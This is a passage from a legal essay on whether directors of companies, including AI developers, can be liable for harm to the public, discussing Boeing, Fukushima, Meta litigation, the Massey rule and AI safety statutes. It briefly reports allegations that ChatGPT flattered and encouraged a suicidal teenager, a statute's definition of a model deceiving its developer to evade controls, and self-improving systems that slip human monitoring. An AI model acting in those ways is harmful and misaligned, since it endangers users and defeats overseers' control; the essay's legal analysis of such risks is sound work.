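The best-known successful oversight claim over deaths outside the company involved automated software, though not AI in the current sense. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after takeoff, killing 157. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

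Boeing's stockholders sued the directors in Delaware. Their complaint, which drew on internal company records, resembled the one against Blue Bell. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but focused on financial matters, the board set aside no regular time for safety, and managers had no instructions to report safety problems to it. After the Lion Air crash, the directors waited more than three weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional. The stockholders alleged that the board had treated the crash as a public-relations problem and had left the plane in service without investigating.

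In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, who would dismiss the door-plug suit five years later, let the case go ahead. She found that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of oversight failure: that the board had no real system for monitoring safety before the first crash, and that it ignored an obvious red flag afterward. Zurn wrote that the dead and their families were the primary victims, but that corporate law recognizes "another set of victims", the company and its stockholders. Roy Shapira, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, called the decision an important moment in corporate law.

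The two sides settled within two months. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million, at the time one of the largest sums ever paid over a failure of oversight, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety and an ombudsman for employees' concerns. The money, less the lawyers' fees, went to Boeing, and the families received none of it. They had to rely on their own lawsuits and on a $500 million fund that Boeing had set up earlier that year under an agreement with the Justice Department, which had charged the company with deceiving regulators.

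Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it about $18.6 billion. Of this, $8.3 billion was compensation to airlines that could not fly their planes, and most of the rest was the cost of slowing and stopping production. Boeing paid the victims' families much less. Victims' claims were also a small part of Blue Bell's losses, and the company ran short of money because it had recalled its products and closed its plants. Safety was mission-critical at both companies mainly because they could not sell an unsafe product. This partly supports the argument, because it gives a board reason to fear a disaster even where damages are low. But much of the financial pressure came from regulators and customers, who may not react the same way to an AI system that is dangerous to outsiders and useful to the people who pay for it.

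### The Fukushima executives

A Japanese court has taken the argument further than any American court. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. A Japanese statute gives the operator of a nuclear plant unlimited liability for accident damage, without proof of fault. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), therefore owed compensation to the displaced people whether or not its managers had been careless.

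A group of shareholders sued TEPCO's former executives on the company's behalf in 2012. Ten years later, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen, worth more than $90 billion at the time. The four were the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, the former president Masataka Shimizu, and two former vice presidents, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. The court added up what the accident had cost TEPCO:

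| Cost to TEPCO | Trillion yen |
|---|---|
| Compensation to people and businesses harmed by the accident | 7.1 |
| Removing and storing contaminated soil and other material | 4.6 |
| Decommissioning the reactors | 1.6 |
| Total | 13.3 |

More than half of the award was thus for money that TEPCO had to pay to outsiders. Evacuees' losses had become the company's losses, and the court held the executives liable for them. But the evacuees would have received nothing directly, because the executives owed the money to TEPCO. The four men could also never have paid more than a tiny part of it.

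The executives' liability depended on whether they should have foreseen the tsunami. In 2002 a government research body had warned that a large earthquake could cause a tsunami anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including the stretch near Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO staff used this assessment to estimate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which stood about 10 metres above the sea. Muto asked an engineering society to study the question further, and the company took no precautions in the meantime. The District Court thought the 2002 assessment was reliable enough that the executives should have acted on it. It found that they could have made the main buildings watertight and that this would probably have prevented the disaster.

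In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the decision on largely the same evidence. It held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, because the assessment did not give them strong enough grounds to stop the reactors while they built defences. Three months earlier, Japan's Supreme Court had upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro in a criminal case over the same accident. The shareholders have appealed the High Court's ruling to the Supreme Court.

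TEPCO's liability to the public was about as strict as liability can be, so the first steps of the argument held. The shareholders still lost on appeal, because holding a company liable without fault does not show that its managers were at fault. Some scholars want strict liability for AI developers, which would help victims recover damages. The Fukushima case suggests that it would do much less to make directors personally responsible for a disaster that experts disagreed about in advance.

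The suit would have been harder to bring in Delaware. The Japanese shareholders had to show only that the executives had been careless, while shareholders of a Delaware company would usually have to prove bad faith. Muto had responded to an alarming estimate by asking specialists to check it, and a Delaware judge might well have seen that as a reasonable business decision.

### Suits over social media and chatbots

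The closest evidence on AI comes from suits over social media recommendation systems and chatbots. The first trial over social media addiction was *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a suit that a 20-year-old woman brought in Los Angeles. She said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health.

On 25 March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Half of this was punitive damages, according to *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*, published by The Lanier Law Firm, which represented her. Meta's share was $4.2 million. Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites from most claims over what their users post, but K.G.M.'s lawyers challenged the design of the products. They pointed to feeds that never end, videos that play automatically, and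 notifications timed to bring users back. The jury also saw internal documents in which, according to Gadinis, employees discussed addiction as a goal of the product.

Petrin and Gadinis argue that a verdict like this one changes the directors' position as well as the company's. Petrin quotes John Coates, a professor of corporate law at Harvard, who asked shortly after the verdict what the boards of Meta and Alphabet would "do with this fact". Coates answered that boards cannot ignore evidence that their companies cause harm. On this reasoning, Meta's directors can no longer say they were not told about the harm.

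The $4.2 million verdict against Meta was financially trivial, equal to about 11 minutes of the company's 2025 sales of $201 billion. Fortune (2026) concluded that the March verdicts, which included $375 million in penalties in New Mexico, had not really hurt Meta's business. The number of similar claims matters more. If 5,000 plaintiffs each won as much from Meta as K.G.M. did, it would owe $21 billion, about a third of its 2025 profit. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reported thousands of pending claims. Meta may also have to pay for its own defence. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) reported that a Delaware judge had ruled that its insurers did not have to defend it, because the suits described deliberate acts and not accidents.

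In a much larger case, state attorneys general accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, misleading the public about the dangers and illegally collecting data from children under 13. The trial began in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the parties settled eight days later. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the judge approved the agreement within hours.

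Sources differ on the size of the settlement. Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media case* (2026) cites court papers that put the maximum at $16.68 billion, while the Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) puts it at $17.1 billion. Meta (2026) put it at about $18 billion over ten years, of which $12.7 billion is certain. The company will owe the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) reports that $459.2 million settled six states' separate privacy claims, which may explain some of the difference.

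Meta also agreed to change its products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that some of these changes would have been hard to obtain through legislation. The changes are probably the best evidence for the liability view, because a threat of damages made a company with a controlling founder accept limits on its main products.

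Meta settled for much less than it might have lost at trial. It had calculated that a loss could cost it up to $1.4 trillion, close to its whole market value, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The settlement was about 27% of one year's profit, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta can spread the payments over a decade. Engstrom called this "hardly a body blow". In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about their privacy, and Meta is appealing. The state had sought more, arguing that only a sum large enough to move the share price would change the company's behaviour. Associated Press' *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026) reported that the shares were trading 2% higher just after the announcement.

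As in the *Boeing* case, most of the people who were hurt will not be paid from the settlement. The money goes to the states, and California has earmarked its share for work on young people's mental health. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that the suits by individuals and school districts continue.

The last step of the argument, a suit by a shareholder, has since begun as well. On 17 November 2026 a shareholder sued Zuckerberg and other leaders of Meta, alleging that they had put profit ahead of young users' safety and so caused the settlement (Berg, 2026, *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal*). If it follows the usual course, the suit will settle for a small part of what Meta paid. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Meta paid a federal fine of $5 billion, and the shareholders' suit over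 it settled for $190 million. No shareholder had ever won a case on the theory that directors completely failed to oversee a company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025).

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the same kind of claim against one of the leading AI developers. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on the model GPT-4o, encouraged him to depend on it and discussed methods of suicide with him. In their complaint, which they amended that October, they blame the model's memory of past conversations, imitation of human mannerisms, flattery of users and constant availability. They also allege that OpenAI overruled its safety team's request for more testing time in order to launch ahead of a competitor. The case had not reached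 a verdict when Gadinis discussed it in July 2026.

Gadinis compares the overruled request to the red flags in *Marchand*. He also links the claims against OpenAI's officers to the *McDonald's* decision on officers' duty of oversight. That link is doubtful, because officers owe the duty to the company, not to its customers. The Raines can sue an officer for negligence, but only OpenAI, or a stockholder acting for it, could sue for poor oversight. A large award to the Raines might well lead to such a suit.

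### A catastrophe without precedent

In these cases, the harm had already happened at least once, and sometimes many times, before anyone sued the directors. An epidemic that someone started with the help of an AI model would be the first of its kind, so several steps of the argument would be weaker.

Victims who sue for negligence must show that the company could have foreseen the kind of harm they suffered. AI developers may be more exposed on this point than TEPCO was, since several of them have warned publicly that their models could help someone build a biological weapon. In the epidemic example, the safety staff had also put the danger in writing, so the developer would find it hard to convince a jury that nobody could have imagined it. Foreseeability also matters when a stockholder sues the directors, but the standard there is higher. Petrin concedes that a breach of managers' duties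 is harder to show when the harm was difficult to anticipate. A court would probably ask how likely the staff thought an epidemic was, how good their evidence was, and whether other experts agreed. Two Japanese courts gave opposite answers to similar questions about a wave that TEPCO's own staff had calculated.

Causation is a more serious problem. The families would have to prove that the attacker would probably have failed without the model. The company would reply that he could have found the same information in journals or through a competitor's system. The company's records of his conversations might settle the question, but it would have none if he had run a freely downloadable model on his own computer. Even in *K.G.M.*, where the plaintiff had used the two products for years, the jury deliberated for nine days. Bloomberg Government saw the case as showing how hard it is to determine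 how much of a young person's distress comes from social media.

The company would also say that the attacker was responsible. Courts often excuse a careless defendant when someone else's deliberate crime was the immediate cause of the injury. They make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a landlord in a dangerous area leaves the locks broken. Releasing a model that can help to design a pathogen could fall under this exception, though no American court seems to have decided the question. A jury that blames both the company and the person who used its product may still assign the company the smaller share. In 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash in which its Autopilot system was on, and the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone.

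Pending suits may show how far the exception reaches. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account whose user appeared to be planning gun violence. According to Gadinis, a safety team urged the company to tell the authorities, but its leaders only closed the account because the threat did not meet their standard of "credible and imminent". In February 2026 the account's owner carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Seven suits against OpenAI followed in a federal court in San Francisco. OpenAI had a warning about one user, which the developer in the epidemic example might not have. The plaintiffs could therefore win without establishing much about a company that released a dangerous model but had no such warning.

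If an AI system caused the harm while pursuing some task of its own, and no human intended it, the company could not blame a criminal. But some legal claims would require the victims to prove that the defendant knew of the harm or intended it, and Petrin notes that there may be nobody at the company who did. He thinks such gaps will be rare, because the harm can usually be traced to a failure in design, testing or supervision. He makes an exception, important here, for cases where everyone took reasonable care and an unforeseeable harm happened anyway.

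The families' difficulties would also weaken the stockholder's case against the directors. If the claims looked unlikely to succeed, the directors could reasonably treat them as a small financial risk, however many people might die. They could treat harm beyond what the company can pay the same way, since stockholders cannot lose more than they have invested.

The lack of earlier claims matters most to oversight suits that depend on red flags. Petrin is most confident about harms that are "already the subject of (successful) litigation", which directors cannot credibly claim to have overlooked. Lawsuits over suicides have put AI companies on notice about vulnerable users, but those suits give little warning about epidemics, and Delaware judges have generally wanted a close connection between the warning a board ignored and the disaster that followed. Boeing's directors had such a warning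 after the Lion Air crash, before a second crash killed 157 people, whereas the first AI-assisted epidemic might do most of its damage before anyone could sue.

Directors who had no warning can still be liable if they never tried to set up a system for monitoring a mission-critical risk. Boeing's stockholders had such a claim about the years before the first crash. If an AI developer's board received no reports on catastrophic misuse, its directors would be vulnerable to the same claim after a first disaster, provided the company survived and a judge agreed that the risk was central to its business. The directors in the epidemic example had received such a report and questioned the staff about it before voting.

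## The view that safety laws bring public harm inside the duty

A board may be able to treat the likely damages as a cost of selling a dangerous product, but it cannot treat the penalty for breaking a statute that way. Some lawyers conclude that legislators can make public safety part of directors' duties without changing corporate law, because loyalty to the company requires directors to avoid a dangerous act once it is illegal.

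If such a statute had forbidden the release in the epidemic example, the directors could not have defended their vote by showing that they had read the staff's report, questioned its findings and expected a large profit.

### The Massey rule

The best-known statement of the rule comes from a case about coal mining. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine belonged to Massey Energy, whose chief executive, Don Blankenship, believed he knew more about mine safety than the federal inspectors. In a 2005 memo he told his superintendents to ignore requests to do anything except "run coal", including requests to build overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation system. In 2008 Massey pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a fire that had killed two miners. The same year it agreed to pay $20 million to settle claims that it had violated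 its clean-water permits about 4,500 times.

Massey's stockholders sued its directors and officers to recover what the explosion had cost the company. The claims came before Leo Strine, who would later write the *Marchand* opinion, because Massey had agreed to merge with a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources. The stockholders wanted him to block the merger, which would transfer their claims to Alpha. He declined, but first he had to consider how strong the claims were.

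Strine (2011) wrote in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." He reasoned that the statute under which companies incorporate permits them to pursue only "lawful business" by "lawful acts". A company therefore has no authority to seek profit unlawfully, and directors who knowingly make it do so cannot claim to be serving it. They can lobby against a law they dislike, but until that law changes, they must try in good faith to have the company obey it.

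Under this rule, a board cannot defend a violation by weighing costs and benefits, for example by showing that the fine was smaller than the profit or that inspectors rarely came. Strine also pointed out that mine safety laws exist to protect miners, not Massey's stockholders, and to curb the incentive to create externalities in the pursuit of profit. A stockholder who enforces this duty therefore helps enforce a law that legislators wrote to protect other people.

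Bubb and Cohen (2026), in *Splitting Caremark's Atom*, dispute the economists' argument that companies may treat fines as prices, with the expected penalty as the measure of what compliance is worth. They rely on a distinction between prices and sanctions that the law professor Robert Cooter drew in 1984. A price is a charge for something the state permits, such as a tax on emissions, and it represents the state's estimate of the harm. A sanction is a penalty for something the state forbids. Legislators tend to forbid conduct when they can describe the right conduct more reliably than they can put a value on the harm, and they set fines based on deterrence, culpability and the offender's gain. A company that breaks the law whenever the fine is less than the profit is treating the fine as a measure of harm, although fines are not designed to measure it.

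This argument suits AI well because a legislature could require a particular test or forbid a particular release even though nobody can reliably estimate the expected harm from an engineered epidemic. But the argument depends entirely on the quality of the rule. If the law requires only paperwork, a board can comply fully without reducing the risk to the public.

Proving disloyalty is hard even when the company has clearly broken the law. Strine noted that the claims would fail if Massey's directors had honestly tried to run the mines lawfully but had not succeeded. A stockholder would have to prove what each director knew. Strine was cautious even about Blankenship, because he saw some tension in the idea that a man bent on profit had knowingly risked destroying a profitable mine. Directors of an AI company could make a similar argument after a catastrophe. That argument would not excuse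 a knowing violation, but it might help them deny that they had foreseen its consequences.

No court decided whether Massey's directors had been disloyal. After the merger went ahead, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2017 because stockholders who give up their shares in a merger lose the right to sue on the company's behalf (*In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*). Blankenship went to prison for a year, but for the federal crime of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. The rule has lasted. In an October 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Robert Rhee listed a knowing violation of law as one of four forms of corporate bad faith, separate from a failure of oversight.

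### The Meta privacy trial

Stockholders can rarely show that a board ordered a violation, so they more often claim that the directors breached their duty of oversight by ignoring signs of one. The suit over Facebook's handling of users' data went further than any earlier claim of this kind and shows what has to happen before directors are liable for a breach of the law.

A legal rule had to exist first. In 2012 Facebook, now Meta, settled a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint by accepting a consent order about users' privacy. Once a company agrees to such an order, it is legally bound by it, and the FTC can seek penalties if the company disobeys.

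The stockholders also needed a violation and a loss. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The FTC charged Facebook with breaching the 2012 order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle, according to The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023). The users had lost privacy, but the $5 billion was a loss to the company itself, which a stockholder could try to recover from the directors.

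Finally, the stockholders had to connect the violation to the people in charge. They alleged that the directors had let Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, run an illegal data-harvesting business. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025) reports that they also alleged the board had agreed to the FTC settlement partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability.

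In May 2023 Travis Laster refused to dismiss the privacy case against Meta's directors. In remarks that SecurityWeek published, he said the complaint described directors who "were on notice of the law breaking" and had either gone along with it or consciously disregarded it. A year later he dismissed *McRitchie*. The harms in *McRitchie* were arguably worse, but the privacy plaintiffs could point to an order that Meta had allegedly disobeyed.

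The trial began on 16 July 2025. It was the first of an oversight claim under *Caremark*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The stockholders wanted $8 billion from Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers, although Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) puts the original claim at $7 billion or more. Their first difficulty was proving that Meta had breached the 2012 order, because the company's $5 billion settlement with the FTC had not proved the FTC's charges. Neil Richards, a law professor who testified for the stockholders, found weaknesses in Meta's privacy program but conceded under cross-examination that he could not say whether the company had breached the order, according to BusinessWorld's *Trial begins as Meta investors try to recoup $8 billion*.

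The defendants, who denied all the allegations, settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified, for $190 million, about 2.4% of the $8 billion claim. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the money came from the directors' and officers' liability insurance and that the stockholders' lawyers would ask for up to 30% of it. The rest went to Meta. The board also agreed to new policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblower protection.

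In *Massey*, Strine explained why such cases might be worth much less than the losses that led to them. If a stockholder proves that directors knowingly did wrong, the directors' insurers may refuse to pay, and even wealthy directors may not be able to cover a loss that large. Both sides therefore have reason to settle for a sum the insurers will pay, and directors seldom pay with their own money despite the strict rule against knowing violations.

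This view may still change what boards do because, as Bubb and Cohen point out, legal standards shape the advice lawyers give directors even when nobody sues. A general counsel can end the discussion by telling a board that a release is illegal, but not by warning that it could lead to expensive lawsuits.

The line between legal and illegal risks also determines which suits survive a motion to dismiss. Bubb and Cohen found that, among claims that a board had no monitoring system, every one that survived had involved compliance with the law rather than business risk alone. Pollman (2019), in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience*, observed that courts draw this line even though both lawful and unlawful risks can harm society.

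A company can also escape the Delaware rule by reincorporating elsewhere. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) argues that Nevada and the Cayman Islands have effectively abolished directors' duty to monitor for illegality, and that their procedural rules block most suits even over deliberate violations. Twitter moved to Nevada in 2023, when it became X, and Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink followed in 2024. Meta has considered leaving Delaware. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, still allows suits over knowing violations. Prosecutors and regulators can enforce the safety statute itself wherever a company is incorporated.

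### What the AI statutes require

For an AI developer, the strength of this view depends on what the law forbids. The table sets out three of the main laws written for the most capable models. These laws identify such models partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, which is a rough measure of scale.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
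| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; send the state summaries of risk assessments from internal use; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
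| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with thresholds similar to California's | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

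The two American laws mostly require companies to publish and report. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses such risks and decides whether its precautions are good enough. But the statute sets no limit on acceptable risk and does not require the developer to get permission before a release.

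New York came closer to imposing a duty to be safe. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. A board that releases a model against its safety staff's advice now has to show that it followed its framework and told the truth, whereas under the original bill it might have had to defend the release as reasonable.

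Suppose the developer in the epidemic example is subject to SB 53. Under its published framework, it will release a model if its staff put the chance of a mass-casualty attack below 1%. They put the chance at 0.5% for the new model and think such an attack would kill about a million people. The company publishes an accurate summary of the assessment, installs the safeguards it promised and releases the model. It has imposed an expected loss of 5,000 lives on the public without breaking SB 53. The directors knew about the danger, but they did not knowingly violate the law, so the *Massey* rule does not apply to them.

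The result changes if the staff's estimate is 2%. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so the release would be illegal. The directors could not approve it on the ground that $1 million is trivial compared with the expected profit. This example best supports the view that AI safety laws have already changed directors' duties. The law now penalizes a company for breaking a promise that it once made voluntarily and could break at will, and by the logic of *Massey*, a director who knowingly has the company break that promise is disloyal.

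However, the board can lawfully raise the threshold in the framework to 3% before the release. SB 53 requires the company to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. The law also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, since a company cannot easily violate a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. Publication lets critics, customers and employees see a weaker framework and object to it, but their objections would not make the release illegal.

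A stockholder's suit over a breach of SB 53 might not be worth much either, because the company's own loss could be small. Meta's stockholders sued over a $5 billion payment to the FTC, while a developer that broke its framework once would owe California at most $1 million. The suit would be valuable only if the violation also led to a disaster that cost the company a great deal, and the stockholder could prove the connection.

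The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring providers to "mitigate" systemic risks as well as assess them. A fine of 3% of turnover would be about $6 billion for a company with Meta's 2025 sales. But the Act does not fix an acceptable level of risk. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which they set their own criteria for acceptable risk and explain them to the EU's AI Office. A dispute about whether a company mitigated enough would probably depend on expert judgment, and it would be hard to prove that directors who relied on respectable experts knowingly broke the law.

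The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Like the FTC's order to Facebook, such an order would set out what one named company had to do, so directors who ignored it could hardly claim to have misunderstood the law.

### Self-improving systems

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that some boards are already exposed, even if no catastrophe has happened. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the code, models or training procedures that determine how it improves, so that each version is better at making the next. The argument covers only systems whose changes last, whose ability to improve themselves compounds, and whose self-improvement is under little human control.

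Ordinary engineering decisions make such a system hard to govern. A company may turn off permanent logs because they slow the system down, or let a model deploy its own code without a person's approval. After enough cycles, managers may be unable to work out why the system behaves as it does, and so have nothing reliable to tell the board. The essay contends that companies skip these controls to save money, which makes the failure deliberate. If the directors never asked whether the controls existed, they may have failed to set up a reporting system for a mission-critical risk. Under the *McDonald's* decision, the executives who designed the AI system could also face liability.

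The argument is weakest where it infers bad faith from a deliberate saving. Companies save money on monitoring all the time, and Delaware judges usually treat the amount they spend as a business judgment. Stanford Law School's essay concedes that a governance failure alone is not enough, and that no court has yet treated the controllability of self-improving AI as mission-critical. Its strongest case is a board whose advisers told it that particular design choices would make the system impossible to monitor, and which went ahead without demanding adequate controls, though few plaintiffs will find minutes recording that advice.

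The essay advises general counsel to present the subject to the board as a matter of safety and compliance, not business risk, because oversight claims about compliance are more likely to succeed. This is sensible advice if there is a law to comply with. A company that trains models covered by SB 53 must report on catastrophic risks from internal use, which would include experiments in self-improvement before any public release. It must also report critical safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A board that knowingly let the company hide such an incident would face a serious risk of liability under *Massey*.

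A company below the statute's thresholds does not take on a legal duty by using a new label in its minutes. The essay suggests that a medium-sized logistics firm with a self-rewriting routing program might make a cleaner test case than a leading AI laboratory. That seems doubtful, because SB 53 would not cover the firm, as the essay says, and a stockholder would have to base the whole case on what the directors knew about the program. A court could easily see a badly monitored routing program as a business risk.

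Even for the leading laboratories, SB 53 supports a narrower claim than the essay's title implies. Directors must make an honest effort to have the company report what it knows about the system, but the statute does not require them to stop developing a system they cannot control unless the company's own framework commits it to stop. The essay makes a good case that directors should demand logs, approval gates and regular reports. It does not show that a board would be liable if it received those reports and continued development anyway.

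### Whether voluntary standards count

Many of the most detailed rules for AI safety come from standards bodies, industry groups and AI companies. Stanford Law School's essay relies on two sets of these rules, a risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal agency) and a set of principles that the essay's author maintains. It acknowledges that neither is positive law, but suggests that a court could use them to judge whether a board had any reasonable system.

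A Delaware ruling on cybersecurity shows that such guidance may help a plaintiff very little. In 2020 SolarWinds, a software company, discovered that hackers had tampered with its updates and used them to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Its stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee the risk. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Sam Glasscock, who had also dismissed the Goldman Sachs suit, dismissed the case. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

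The stockholders had relied on cybersecurity guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the New York Stock Exchange, but Glasscock did not think it was positive law requiring the company to manage the risk in a particular way. The hackers had committed crimes, but the complaint did not show that SolarWinds had. He also found no bad faith in the board's monitoring. Bubb and Cohen note that it was enough to have general committees whose responsibilities included cybersecurity, even though the full board had received no briefing on it.

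In *Bingle*, a criminal exploited the company's product and harmed outsiders as well as stockholders. An AI-assisted epidemic could follow the same pattern. If no statute required the developer to take a particular precaution, its directors could cite *Bingle* in their defense, even if every major standards body had recommended that precaution. Strong evidence that the directors knew the danger and never tried to monitor it might still distinguish their case, but Delaware courts have not yet allowed such a claim without a legal violation.

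The White House Accord on Super Intelligence raises the same problem. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A director who knowingly let a company abandon it would not be breaking positive law, so the *Massey* rule would not apply.

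Legislators or regulators could make the accord's promises legally binding by writing them into a statute or an order. Facebook also agreed to its 2012 privacy commitments, but the FTC put them in an order backed by penalties. A signatory could also break existing law by lying to customers or investors about whether it was keeping its promises. But the violation would be the deception, so a company could avoid it by announcing that it no longer intended to keep them.

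The accord could still affect oversight suits through the information it produces. An auditor's warning to a board committee would make it harder for directors to deny that they knew of a violation. But if the auditor warned of a grave danger that no law addressed, having the committee would help the directors defend themselves. Boeing's board had a safety committee and received regular reports, and a court ruled in its favor in August 2026. After the ruling, Jim Beha, a lawyer at Baker Botts, told Bloomberg (2026) that directors who do their jobs need not worry about oversight claims. An AI company's directors could point to their own committee and auditor in the same way, even if they had heard the warning and decided to release the model.

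## The view that directors should owe a duty to the public

A safety statute protects people only against acts that legislators have thought to forbid. Some scholars would therefore have directors owe a duty to people other than shareholders, called a stakeholder duty. A board planning a lawful but dangerous AI release would then have to weigh the lives of people who own no shares.

The most modest proposals would let directors consider the public if they wish, and the most ambitious would create a new type of company for AI developers. The proposals differ most in who could sue a director who ignored the public and what that director would lose.

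### Permission without a claim

More than thirty American states, though not Delaware, have constituency statutes, which let directors consider the interests of groups other than stockholders. Pennsylvania's statute lists employees, suppliers, customers, creditors and communities. Many states passed these laws in the 1980s to help boards resist hostile takeovers.

A director who ignores the community does not breach a constituency statute, and the community cannot sue to enforce it, so the families in the epidemic example would gain nothing from such a statute. It helps only a board that wants to be careful, because the directors can cite it if a stockholder sues them for delaying a profitable model. Delaware directors can usually get the same protection by linking the delay to the company's future, so a constituency statute would add most when they cannot plausibly make that link or when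 the company is up for sale.

Some countries require directors to consider more than shareholders' interests. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article about companies that use AI rather than build it, compares statutes from the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and India. British directors must promote the company's success for its shareholders and have regard to employees, the community and the environment as they do so. Indian directors must act in the interests of the company, its shareholders, its employees and the community. But the article finds that employees have an "exceptionally limited ability" to enforce these duties, and outsiders presumably have no more. In 2023 an English court refused to let the environmental group ClientEarth sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy, partly because it was for the directors to weigh the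 competing considerations. ClientEarth could ask the court's permission only because it had bought a few Shell shares.

### Shareholders' consciences

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that directors should still focus on shareholders but take a broader view of what shareholders want. They agree with Milton Friedman's 1970 essay that executives should run a company as its owners desire. Friedman wrote that this generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. But the owners are ultimately ordinary people, Hart and Zingales point out, and some of them pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. Someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution would probably want a company she owns to do the same.

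Friedman's supporters reply that companies should make money and let shareholders give it to good causes. This works only if the money can undo the harm. Walmart sold high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings, and Hart and Zingales argue that refusing to sell them might do more good than paying out the profits for shareholders to spend on gun control. An engineered epidemic is a more extreme case, because shareholders' donations could not reverse the deaths.

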